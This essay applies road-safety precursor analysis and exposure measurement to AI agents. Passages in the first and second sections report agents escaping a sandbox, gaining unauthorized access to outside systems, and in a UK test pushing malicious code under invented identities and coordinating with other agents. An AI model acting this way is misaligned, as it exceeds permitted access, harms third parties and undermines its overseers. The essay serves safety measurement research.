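# Which lessons about accident precursors carry over from automated driving to general-purpose AI agents

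## What accident precursors are and how driving data are used to study them

An accident precursor is a minor or harmless event that may signal that a serious accident has become more likely. Serious accidents are usually too rare to show a trend, so people study these more frequent events. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry have built systems for reporting precursors, and road-safety researchers now apply the same idea to self-driving cars.

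Definitions of accident precursors vary. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a committee defined them as the "conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents". A later chapter of the same volume, the National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), defines a precursor more narrowly as an event or group of events that must occur for an accident to happen. Applying this narrower definition requires knowing how an accident would unfold. The committee thought that a precise definition of what to report might be impossible for new or immature technologies.

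An automated driving system is hardware and software that does all of the driving within stated limits. Engineers call those limits the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and speeds for which a company designed the system. The Heritage Foundation's *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles* describes Level 4, the level at which robotaxis operate, as operation without human intervention in defined areas or conditions. Autovista24's *Uber vehicles involved in multiple incidents before fatal crash* (2019) reports an example of a minor event, in which an Uber test car hit a cycle-lane bollard that was bent into its lane.

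A general-purpose AI agent is an AI system that pursues varied tasks through software tools such as browsers, code and online accounts, with limited human supervision. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. According to *Governance & Regulation*, a page of an online survey of such agents, an agent makes a sequence of decisions by itself, acts on outside systems and may hand parts of the work to other agents before a person reviews anything. In a hypothetical minor event, a company asks an agent to correct one spreadsheet, and the agent also overwrites another in the same folder. A colleague notices and restores the old version within minutes.

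Serious failures by AI agents have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox (a closed test environment) and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) lists that breach among the containment failures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed within a few weeks. It is an open question whether a steady count of minor failures, such as overwritten spreadsheets, would have given any warning of the breach.

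### The inference in five steps

For cars, the reasoning from minor events to serious ones goes like this:

1. Count the minor events that lie above a fixed reporting threshold.
2. Divide the count by exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm, to get a rate. For cars the usual unit is the mile.
3. Compare rates only where the operating conditions are alike.
4. Order the events by severity.
5. Show that the rate of minor events predicts the rate of severe ones because the two share causes.

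A fall in minor events implies a proportional fall in severe ones only if the ratio between them stays the same. The rate of severe events is *s = r × m*, where *m* is the rate of minor events and *r* is the number of severe events per minor one. Suppose a fleet has 10 minor contacts per million miles and one severe crash for every 1,000 minor contacts, or one severe crash per 100 million miles. A software update then halves the minor contacts. If *r* has stayed the same, severe crashes have halved too. But if the update only stopped the cars from scraping kerbs, and those scrapes could never have become severe crashes, then severe crashes are as frequent as before and *r* has doubled. An estimate that used the new minor rate and the old *r* would be half the true severe rate.

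Researchers study accident precursors because severe outcomes are hard to measure. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, estimate that demonstrating a difference in severe outcomes would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

The earlier steps also have problems. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving under its Standing General Order, including many crashes too slight for a police report. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reduced 3,773 of these reports to 2,450 distinct incidents, mainly by removing duplicates, parking-lot contacts and cases in which the system was not driving. Jang then applied a severity threshold, keeping only incidents with an airbag deployment, a tow, or an injury of grade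 B or worse on KABCO, the police scale that runs from K (killed) to O (no apparent injury). That left 1,052 incidents, or 319 without the tow criterion. Operators tow a car that cannot resume driving by itself, whatever the damage, so the larger number partly reflects how companies run their fleets. Choosing a threshold also involves a trade-off, which the National Academy of Engineering committee described in general terms. A high threshold misses dangerous events that nobody anticipated, while a low one can swamp the staff with false alarms.

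Calculating crash rates requires mileage, which only a few operators publish. One is Waymo, the robotaxi company that accounts for most US driverless crash reports. Lin and colleagues discuss a study by Kusano and others that compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver on board, with human benchmarks. They add that crash rates per mile still depend on geography, road type and operating conditions. For example, a car has fewer chances per mile to hit someone in a quiet suburb than downtown on a Saturday night.

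Crash severity can be measured by the injuries themselves or by Delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the collision. But severe crashes are not necessarily stronger versions of mild ones. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) presents a statistical model of injury severity in automated-driving crashes. In that model, the movements of the two parties and the type of the other road user mainly separated crashes without injury from crashes with minor injury. Increases in the same factors did not account for the more severe injuries, which is a problem for any argument that assumes mild and severe crashes share causes.

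### Four findings from driving

Four findings from driving research bear on the inference, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

Counts of human interventions are not comparable between companies. California has long collected reports of disengagements, the moments when control passes from the system to a human. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that reporting practices may differ between manufacturers and years, and *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that the state does not require uniform terms for the causes. Lin and colleagues agree that the counts are not comparable.

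Minor events predict serious ones better within a crash type than across types. H. W. Heinrich, an industrial safety engineer, wrote in 1941 that no-injury accidents and major injuries have, on average, the same predominant causes. Knipling and af Wåhlberg argue in *The Heterogeneity Principle* that this is untrue of road crashes. They re-examined the 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary people driving. Guo and colleagues had used it in 2010 to argue that near-crashes resemble crashes. In that study, 54% of the 69 crashes involved only one moving vehicle, compared with 8% of the 761 near-crashes. Knipling and af Wåhlberg also compared two national crash investigations, one devoted to large trucks. Within each investigation, the causes of single-vehicle and multi-vehicle crashes correlated negatively (−0.35 and −0.15). Between the investigations, the causes of crashes of the same type correlated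 positively (+0.67 and +0.75).

Kidd and McCartt (2015), in *The relevance of crash type and severity when estimating crash risk*, found a similar split in a larger naturalistic dataset. Rear-end collisions made up 48% of severe crashes and 12% of minor ones, while road departures made up 13% of severe crashes and 64% of minor ones. Pooling crashes of different severity can also hide a risk. Talking on a cellphone was associated with twice the odds of a minor crash, but the association was no longer statistically significant when they counted every crash, including low-risk tyre strikes.

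The case against pooling all crash types is strong, but the case that minor events predict severe ones within a type is weaker. When car and truck crashes of one type have matching causes, this shows that the type has stable causes, but not that its minor events predict its severe ones. Causes also change with severity. Knipling and af Wåhlberg cite one estimate that drivers were drowsy in 3% of no-injury crashes and 15% of fatal ones. These findings are also all about human drivers. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on the definitions), so a ratio of severe to minor events learned from human drivers may not hold for driverless vehicles.

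Researchers often measure near misses by time to collision, the seconds left before two road users would meet if neither changed speed or course. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) finds such measures reliable for ranking the severity of interactions but not for estimating absolute risk, since many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from the most extreme observations to still more extreme ones, can estimate crash probability from near misses. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews work that did this with data from automated vehicles' onboard sensors in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Simulating the Unseen* objects that the method needs strong assumptions about the tail of the distribution, which are hard to check.

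Driving data become weaker evidence when the software changes or the fleet enters a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) examines what an insurer should charge in a city with no record. Its estimate for a city is roughly *Z* times the city's own record plus (1 − *Z*) times the average of all cities, where *Z* is a credibility weight between 0 and 1. With data on 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, the weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so the average still counted for more than the local record.

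A low weight on local evidence can also mean that the cities differ little, which would favor transfer. Pooling the cities predicted far better than treating each one alone, so experience carries over in part. The evidence on software is even thinner. Jang assumes, rather than measures, that each release changes the risk discontinuously, though the assumption is reasonable.

Some serious crashes followed internal warnings, though the evidence here is essentially one case. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under automated control struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, according to the NTSB's official accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Days earlier, Robbie Miller, an operations manager at Uber, had emailed the company's top executives that the cars were "routinely in accidents", according to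 the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*. Smart Cities Dive reports that the email also said the cars were hitting things every 15,000 miles, backup drivers had to take control every one to three miles, and several accidents had not been investigated promptly.

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that investigators later learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, most of them minor rear-end contacts. According to Autovista24, another vehicle had hit the Uber in 33 of them. Being hit by other drivers is a different problem from hitting a pedestrian, so according to the crash-type finding, those 33 should have had little predictive value. Miller's complaint about missing investigations seems the more useful warning, but that judgment is made in hindsight. Without a count of similar emails that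 were not followed by a death, the case shows that a warning existed but not how often such warnings come true.

### Who extends the comparison to AI at large

Missy Cummings, a specialist in automation who had been senior safety adviser at NHTSA, made an early version of the comparison in 2023, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Her ground for it is technical. The software in cars and the large language models behind chatbots both make statistical guesses, about the next steering input in one case and the next word in the other. She draws five lessons:

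- Human error moves from the driving to the coding.
- AI failures are hard to predict.
- Probability estimates are no substitute for judgment under uncertainty.
- Models need constant maintenance. In March 2023 a car run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, hit an articulated bus because its model had placed the rear of the bus where a normal one would end.
- Failures reach the system around the machine, as when some 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and jammed traffic.

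Of the problems Cummings discusses, the closest to a precursor is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. In May 2022 NHTSA wrote to Tesla that it had received 758 complaints about phantom braking in two models. Cummings reports the same fault across many manufacturers, with its cause still unknown. She concludes that AI companies need outside oversight, but does not use phantom braking to infer a rate of severe events. She also contrasts a language model that talks nonsense with a car that kills. That contrast is weaker now that language models act as agents and have broken into another company's systems.

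Lee (2024) argues in *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry* that a productive safety debate "needs to get specific". Lee opens with a survey, covered by the *New York Times* in 2016, that asked whether a car may swerve into a wall, at some risk to its passenger, to avoid a motorcyclist. Counting bollard strikes is more specific than posing such dilemmas.

In the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, Koopman holds that the lessons apply far beyond robotaxis, but he is talking about AI with a body, such as a humanoid robot, rather than software agents. The R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* counts more than 278,000 US road deaths from 2018 to 2024 and concludes that holding back a safer technology also does harm. Lin and colleagues list autonomous agents among the fields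 where their measurement questions arise, but leave open how far their method transfers. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that the obstacle is measuring exposure, because driving incidents can be divided by miles driven, while nearly every other use of AI lacks an agreed unit to divide by.

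## Measuring exposure: miles driven and the candidate units for agents

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. Most of the effort in comparing automated cars with human drivers goes into counting crashes and miles the same way for both. Waymo publishes the fullest example. Its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, and Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million of those miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, this is about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023, a reduction of 82%.

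### Building a crash rate

The 182 crashes come from reports Waymo must file under the Standing General Order. Waymo counts a crash whoever was at fault, and it counts an injury to anyone involved, including people outside its car. It leaves out crashes in which its vehicle made no contact with anything or was properly parked, because police data also exclude such vehicles.

The human figure comes from state police records and from estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its mileage is still small. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to correct for this. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74% (assuming that Waymo divides the reported rate by 0.68). Crash rates are generally higher in dense districts, so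 Waymo also weights each part of a city in the human benchmark by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

Analysts can easily confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. If a robotaxi also crashes once in 100 miles, an analyst who compares it with the rate of one crash in 200 miles will think it is twice as dangerous as the human drivers, when it is equally dangerous. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

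| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The human benchmark varies between cities much more than Waymo's own crash rate does. San Francisco supplies 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had. Measured against Phoenix's human rate, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would have been 66% instead of 90%. The overall 82% reduction therefore depends partly on the mix of cities. It would fall if Waymo drove many more miles in Phoenix and no more in San Francisco, even if its cars drove just as well.

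Waymo says that no perfect comparison with human drivers is available today. The estimate of unreported crashes is national, and reporting may differ from city to city. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not corrected for unreported crashes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. The cities get little or no snow. Waymo also pools all its software releases, so the rate is an average of past versions rather than the rate for the current one. It does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven enough miles to tell a difference in them from chance.

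Critics object that Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring the change from the status quo, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study of claims done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its reduction in bodily-injury claims was 92% compared with all drivers and 90% compared with drivers of recent cars, so the age of the cars seems to matter little. Critics also point out that a robotaxi often has nobody inside to be hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

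Lin and colleagues' objection that miles are not all alike is harder to dismiss. Waymo has accounted for geography and partly for road type, but not for the hour of the day. Waymo also did these calculations itself, although it publishes the mileage and crash identifiers needed to repeat them. In a comment that Waymo (2026) published with its previous update, Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said the consistency across locations supports the conclusions.

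### Why a mile works

An odometer counts miles, which leaves little room for dispute. Miles can also be added across cars, since a million miles driven by one car is roughly the same amount of driving as a million miles split among a thousand cars. More miles mean more chances to collide, because every mile takes the car past other road users. The benchmark comes from human drivers, whose mileage public agencies have estimated for decades.

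Freeway and city miles still carry different risks. Freeways have no crossings and few pedestrians, but collisions there happen at higher speed. Analysts can account for this because they know how miles differ and often have separate mileage figures for each kind. Where they lack those figures, as for sober drivers or night-time driving, they cannot make a separate comparison. Waymo names the lack of data on human exposure as the usual bottleneck.

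For the industry as a whole, even the total mileage is partly a guess. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a national incident rate for automated vehicles, counting property damage as well as injuries. NHTSA recorded 537 such incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The mileage had to come from an industry association's yearly estimates and Waymo's public milestones. To scale up from Waymo to the whole industry, the paper averages two figures for Waymo's share, 49% of the association's mileage and 68% of NHTSA's crash reports. This gives about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the estimated rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles.

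The 68% is a share of crashes. Using it as a share of mileage assumes that Waymo crashes about as often per mile as its competitors, which a crash rate is meant to test. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 using only the 49% and about 7.5 using only the 68%. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the rate still falls, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Driving has an agreed unit of exposure, but not everyone publishes their mileage.

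### What to count for an agent

Santoro argues that a rise in reported AI harms is hard to interpret without an agreed unit of exposure. If reports double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or people may be using twice as much AI. These explanations call for different policies, and a count of reports alone cannot distinguish them. He gives hiring as an example of a missing denominator. Nearly every Fortune 500 company uses software to track job applicants, but employers do not have to disclose when AI helps screen applicants, so the number of decisions it influences is unknown.

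Santoro's discussion of healthcare shows that measuring exposure requires choosing a unit as well as collecting data. A hospital could divide adverse events by every output of an AI model, by every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or by every patient encounter in which an AI system was active. One hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs that no clinician sees. Each choice gives a different rate for the same harms, and Santoro adds that each implies a different view of who is responsible. General-purpose agents have even more candidate units, and all of them have problems.

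Tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, are the easiest unit to count because providers bill by them, but they are a poor measure of the opportunity for harm. If a new model writes twice as much reasoning before each step, its failures per token roughly halve, even though it does just as much damage.

Providers can also count messages, which is sensible for a chatbot because each reply is one chance to give harmful advice. But one message to an agent, such as a request to sort out the overdue invoices, can set off hundreds of steps. As people hand over longer jobs, failures per message will rise even if each step is as safe as before.

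A tool call is a single use of an outside program, such as opening a file or sending an email. The operator's logs can record every one. Tool calls are close to the harm, because an agent that only writes text cannot overwrite a spreadsheet. But reading a file and deleting a database both count as one call, and an agent can write a script that deletes a thousand files in one call. Rereading its work may help an agent fail less, but it also adds harmless calls, which lower the failure rate per call even if the number of failures stays the same.

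Tasks are closer to what people care about, and human workers do them too, so an employer could in principle compare an agent with a clerk. But a task can take a minute or a week, and the operator decides where one ends and the next begins. There is also no obvious equivalent of police crash records for clerks' mistakes, so a human benchmark would have to come from new studies.

Agent-hours, the time that agents spend running, would also allow a comparison with people. Operators can read them from their logs, but the hourly failure rate depends on how fast an agent works. If faster chips let an agent do the same work in half the time, with the same number of failures, that rate doubles. Operators also have to decide whether ten agents working in parallel for an hour count as one agent-hour or ten, and whether to include time spent waiting for a reply.

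Only a provider can count its users, and only on its own service. Counting users also treats someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who runs fifty agents all night, so the rate per user climbs as use becomes heavier. Deployments, meaning separate installations of an agent in organizations, are a worse unit. Each company knows its own deployments and each vendor knows its customers, but there is no public total. A bakery and a bank each count as one deployment, so the rate per deployment depends heavily on which organizations adopt agents.

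Another candidate unit is the opportunity for a given misbehavior. For leaks of private data, the opportunities might be the runs in which an agent could both read private files and reach the internet. This unit matches the definition of exposure most closely, just as encounters with pedestrians are a better measure than miles of the chances to hit one. But somebody has to define the opportunity separately for each misbehavior and then search the logs for it, which is impossible for a misbehavior nobody has thought of. Unlike a car, which can't build new roads, an agent can also create opportunities, for example by opening an account that its operator never gave it.

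To see how much the choice of unit matters, suppose that a company gives an agent to 1,000 employees and counts the files the agent wrongly overwrites. The company then installs a new version, which employees use more and which checks its work more often. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Old version | New version | Change in the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files wrongly overwritten | 20 | 40 | |
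| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 | doubled |
| Agent-hours | 500 | 800 | up 25% |
| Tasks | 10,000 | 20,000 | unchanged |
| Tool calls | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | down 60% |

The company could truthfully report any of these changes. In automated driving, there is much less temptation to pick the most favorable unit, because most people would not accept an alternative to miles.

One part of the precursor argument, the ratio *r* of severe to minor events, does not need a unit of exposure. The ratio is (severe events ÷ exposure) ÷ (minor events ÷ exposure), so the exposure cancels. A company with complete counts of minor and severe failures from the same period of use could calculate *r* without deciding whether to count tasks or tool calls. It would need a unit to compare failure rates between periods, or to predict how many severe failures to expect as use grows. Without a unit, it is therefore harder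 to tell whether agents are getting safer than to tell how minor and severe failures are related, although the second question has its own difficulties.

### Rates that companies have published

AI companies have begun to publish alert counts along with a measure of exposure. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (records of everything an agent did on a job) over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, and no real conversation reached the highest level. The rate of moderate alerts was therefore at most about 1 in 20,000, if each conversation corresponds to one trajectory. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately trying to provoke the models, so the rate for ordinary work would be lower, by an unknown amount.

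After the breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that these incidents involved six runs. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, or one affected run per 23,500. Anthropic's denominator is a count of opportunities, since it covers only runs in which internet access was possible.

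A later, wider search gives a much lower rate. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic found four models that had reached the open internet. Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, some 2,500 times lower than 1 in 47,000. The number of cases barely changed, so most of the difference comes from what Anthropic divided by. Presumably most of the 481 million transcripts record work in which a model had no way to break into anything, just as a parked car has no way to run a red light.

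### The UK test: 19 actions in 122 runs

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cybersecurity test that went wrong in July 2026. AISI staff set AI agents a challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times in total, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

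The simplest rate is the share of runs that contained an unsanctioned action, which was 10 of 122, or 8%. This is an average over models that behaved very differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions across 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. If AISI had run the challenge more often with Mythos 5 and less often with the rest, the overall rate would have been higher without any change in how the models behaved.

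About one run in 12 had a problem. That is half the share implied by the average of 0.16 actions per run, because some runs had several actions. AISI says that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents" and arose mostly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Counted that way, the test produced only a few events.

A rate per action would divide the 19 by the total number of actions the agents took, which AISI's report does not give. The rate would be about 1 in 3,200 if the average run had 500 tool calls, and about 1 in 32,000 if it had 5,000. Even with the total, the rate would divide episodes by steps, because one cataloged action, such as submitting the malicious code, may have taken many tool calls to prepare.

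The runs also differ in length. The worst sequence lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026), but counts as one run, as a short one does. The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An analyst who treated the test as 122 separate trials would be overconfident about the 8%.

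None of these figures is a rate for agents in everyday use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. Some prompts were misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed it could solve the challenge only by going outside the intended scope. The task was a hacking exercise, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading the figures as a failure rate for commercial AI, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings. The rate does not describe AISI's current tests either, because the institute had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

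The comparison with Anthropic's review shows that runs are a less uniform unit of exposure than miles. In cybersecurity evaluations, AISI counted 1 in 12 runs as affected and Anthropic counted 1 in 23,500. But AISI included any unsanctioned action against outsiders, while Anthropic included only successful unauthorized access. AISI had also deliberately opened the internet to its agents, whereas Anthropic was looking for leaks from environments that should have been sealed. The roughly 2,000-fold difference in rates therefore doesn't establish that one set of agents was 2,000 times more dangerous than the other. The rates of 21% and 3% for the two models in AISI's own test are more useful because both models faced the same kind of challenge in the same week, although the 3% rests on a single run.

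### Comparing trends when the rate is unknown

Mengesha and colleagues have a method for working without good denominators. An analyst starts by writing a monitoring question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe, in the form "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [events] per [period]?" The analyst therefore has to choose a unit openly. The method does not determine which unit is right, and two analysts may choose different ones for the same harm.

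The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, preferably from an authoritative source such as crash filings. If there is no such source, the analyst combines proxies. If that also fails, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range, and abstains if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

Comparing the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per exposure puts the harm in one of four classes. It is *escalating* if harm per exposure is rising while exposure grows or holds steady, *mitigating* if exposure is growing but harm per exposure is not, *concentrating* if fewer people are exposed but their outcomes are getting worse, and *receding* if neither trend is getting worse. If either trend is too uncertain, the harm is *unclassifiable*. The method compares trends because a constant bias cancels out. If newspapers report one in fifty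 harmful events both this year and last, a doubling in reports still means a doubling in events.

In their main case study, they estimate in how many US chatbot conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025. For exposure, they started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to an estimate of all US chatbot users, which grew from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. This gave roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

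To measure harm, they used OpenAI's published evaluations to estimate that ChatGPT responded badly 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying these rates by the number of conversations gave 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm rose by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.55 of its 2024 level. (The paper inverts this division, as 3/1.7, but the result is right.) They classify the trend as mitigating, and their simulation gives this class a weight of 58.6%, against 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

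This is a clear improvement on counting news reports. A search of one incident database for the same question gave a count of 2 harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two 2025 entries that described large groups of conversations.

Mengesha and colleagues calculate harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so exposure cancels when they divide harm by it. For 2024 they get 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.6, which is the 60% they started with. The estimated number of users shows that exposure grew, but it contributes almost nothing to the finding that chatbots became safer per conversation. That finding repeats the results of OpenAI's evaluations of its own models and applies them to every other company's chatbots. OpenAI also ran those evaluations on conversations it considered challenging, so the 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. The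 simulation draws the errors in harm and exposure independently, although harm was calculated from exposure, so its percentages are hard to interpret.

The framework addresses one part of Santoro's argument well, because an analyst who follows it cannot report a rising count without asking whether use has risen faster. It also accepts "we cannot tell" as a result, and Mengesha and colleagues classify both AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and deepfake scams that way. But Santoro wanted an agreed denominator that would let regulators hold companies to a safety rate, and the framework leaves the choice of unit to each analyst. A trend also doesn't measure how large the harm is, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Santoro advised an incident-classification project run by Arcadia Impact, MIT FutureTech and the AI Incident Database, and people at the first two organizations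 and the group behind the database wrote the paper, so the framework probably grew out of the same discussions and is not an independent reply.

For agents, biases may also change from one period to the next. In the UK test, a good question to monitor would be how many runs of this challenge with open internet access include an unsanctioned action against outsiders. AISI knows the exact answer for July 2026, but it has since changed the conditions and has no second period to compare. The trend is therefore unclassifiable, even though the number of runs is known exactly. More generally, each new model changes how many steps an agent takes and how people use it, so an analyst who divides by steps will see trends that have nothing to do with safety.

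Mengesha and colleagues could not estimate exposure to cyberattacks, partly because attackers do not declare their activity and failed attacks go unreported. Agents are easier to measure in this respect, because the company that runs an agent can log every tool call and the model provider already counts the tokens. If operators published tool calls by type, counting file reads separately from deletions, analysts could adjust for the mix of actions much as Waymo adjusts for the mix of streets. They would still have no human benchmark, but they could compare one version of an agent with the next.

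## Operating domains: mapped streets and agents with open-ended access

Comparing one version of an agent with the next is fair only if both worked in similar conditions. In driving, the operational design domain states those conditions. A robotaxi company might let its cars drive on the surface streets of one mapped district, at up to 45 miles per hour, by day and night, in rain but not in snow.

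Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, divide a domain into a taxonomy, which lists parameters such as speed or rainfall and their permitted ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters affect one another. A car may cope with 45 miles per hour on a dry road and with heavy rain at 20, but not with heavy rain at 45. Engineers can usually write down the ranges, but some relations, such as those that depend on the weather, are almost impossible to define in advance. A written domain therefore only approximates the conditions a system can handle.

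Christensen and colleagues therefore propose deriving the domain from recorded operation. Each recorded condition inside the domain gives nearby conditions a score between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. A new condition counts as inside if its combined score passes a threshold. If two records give it scores of 0.5 and 0.4, the combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.4) = 0.7. The method works only for conditions that engineers can express as numbers.

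A car can check much of its domain as it drives. A robotaxi rarely leaves its area by accident, because its route planner uses only streets inside the boundary. Weather is harder because it can change mid-trip. The car's sensors can detect fog or a dirty lens, and staff can recall the fleet before a storm. Under J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation, a Level 3 system that reaches its limits asks the person behind the wheel to take over. A Level 4 system must itself bring the car to a "minimal risk condition," usually a stop outside the flow of traffic. But a car can stop in the wrong place, as the stalled Cruise cars that Cummings described did.

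### Why a rate belongs to a domain

A crash rate describes a system and its surroundings together. Waymo's rate of injury crashes, for example, is about 50% higher in Los Angeles than in Phoenix. The ratio of severe to minor events, which the precursor argument assumes to be stable, can also change with the surroundings. Suppose that a company's cars have these rates (the numbers are invented):

| | City streets | Freeways |
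| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor contacts per million miles | 10 | 2 |
| Severe crashes per 1,000 minor contacts | 1 | 20 |
| Severe crashes per 100 million miles | 1 | 4 |

If the company moves half of its driving from city streets to freeways, minor contacts fall from 10 to 6 per million miles, but severe crashes rise from 1 to 2.5 per 100 million miles. The risk of a severe crash has more than doubled, yet someone who watched only the minor contacts would conclude that the cars had become safer. The company can avoid this mistake by tracking the rate of minor contacts and the ratio of severe crashes to minor contacts separately for each kind of road, then weighting them by the miles it expects to drive on each.

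### Carrying experience to a new city

Separate rates don't help in a city where the company has never driven. In a paper on insurance pricing, Jang tries to solve this problem by blending each city's own record with the average of all cities.

Jang took the crash reports that Waymo filed under the Standing General Order between June 2025 and April 2026 and kept those in which the system was verifiably driving. The mileage is estimated from Waymo's published milestones.

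| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on the city's own record | Blended rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The weight comes from a standard actuarial formula, *Z = w / (w + K)*, where *w* is the city's mileage. *K* increases with the noise in a city's record and decreases as the real differences between cities grow. The weights in the table imply that *K* is about 56 million miles, so a city would need that many miles before its own record counted for half of the estimate. Austin has only 7.3 million, so its own rate of 10.15 gets a weight of 0.115 and the four-city average of 5.59 gets 0.885, which gives a blended rate of about 6.1.

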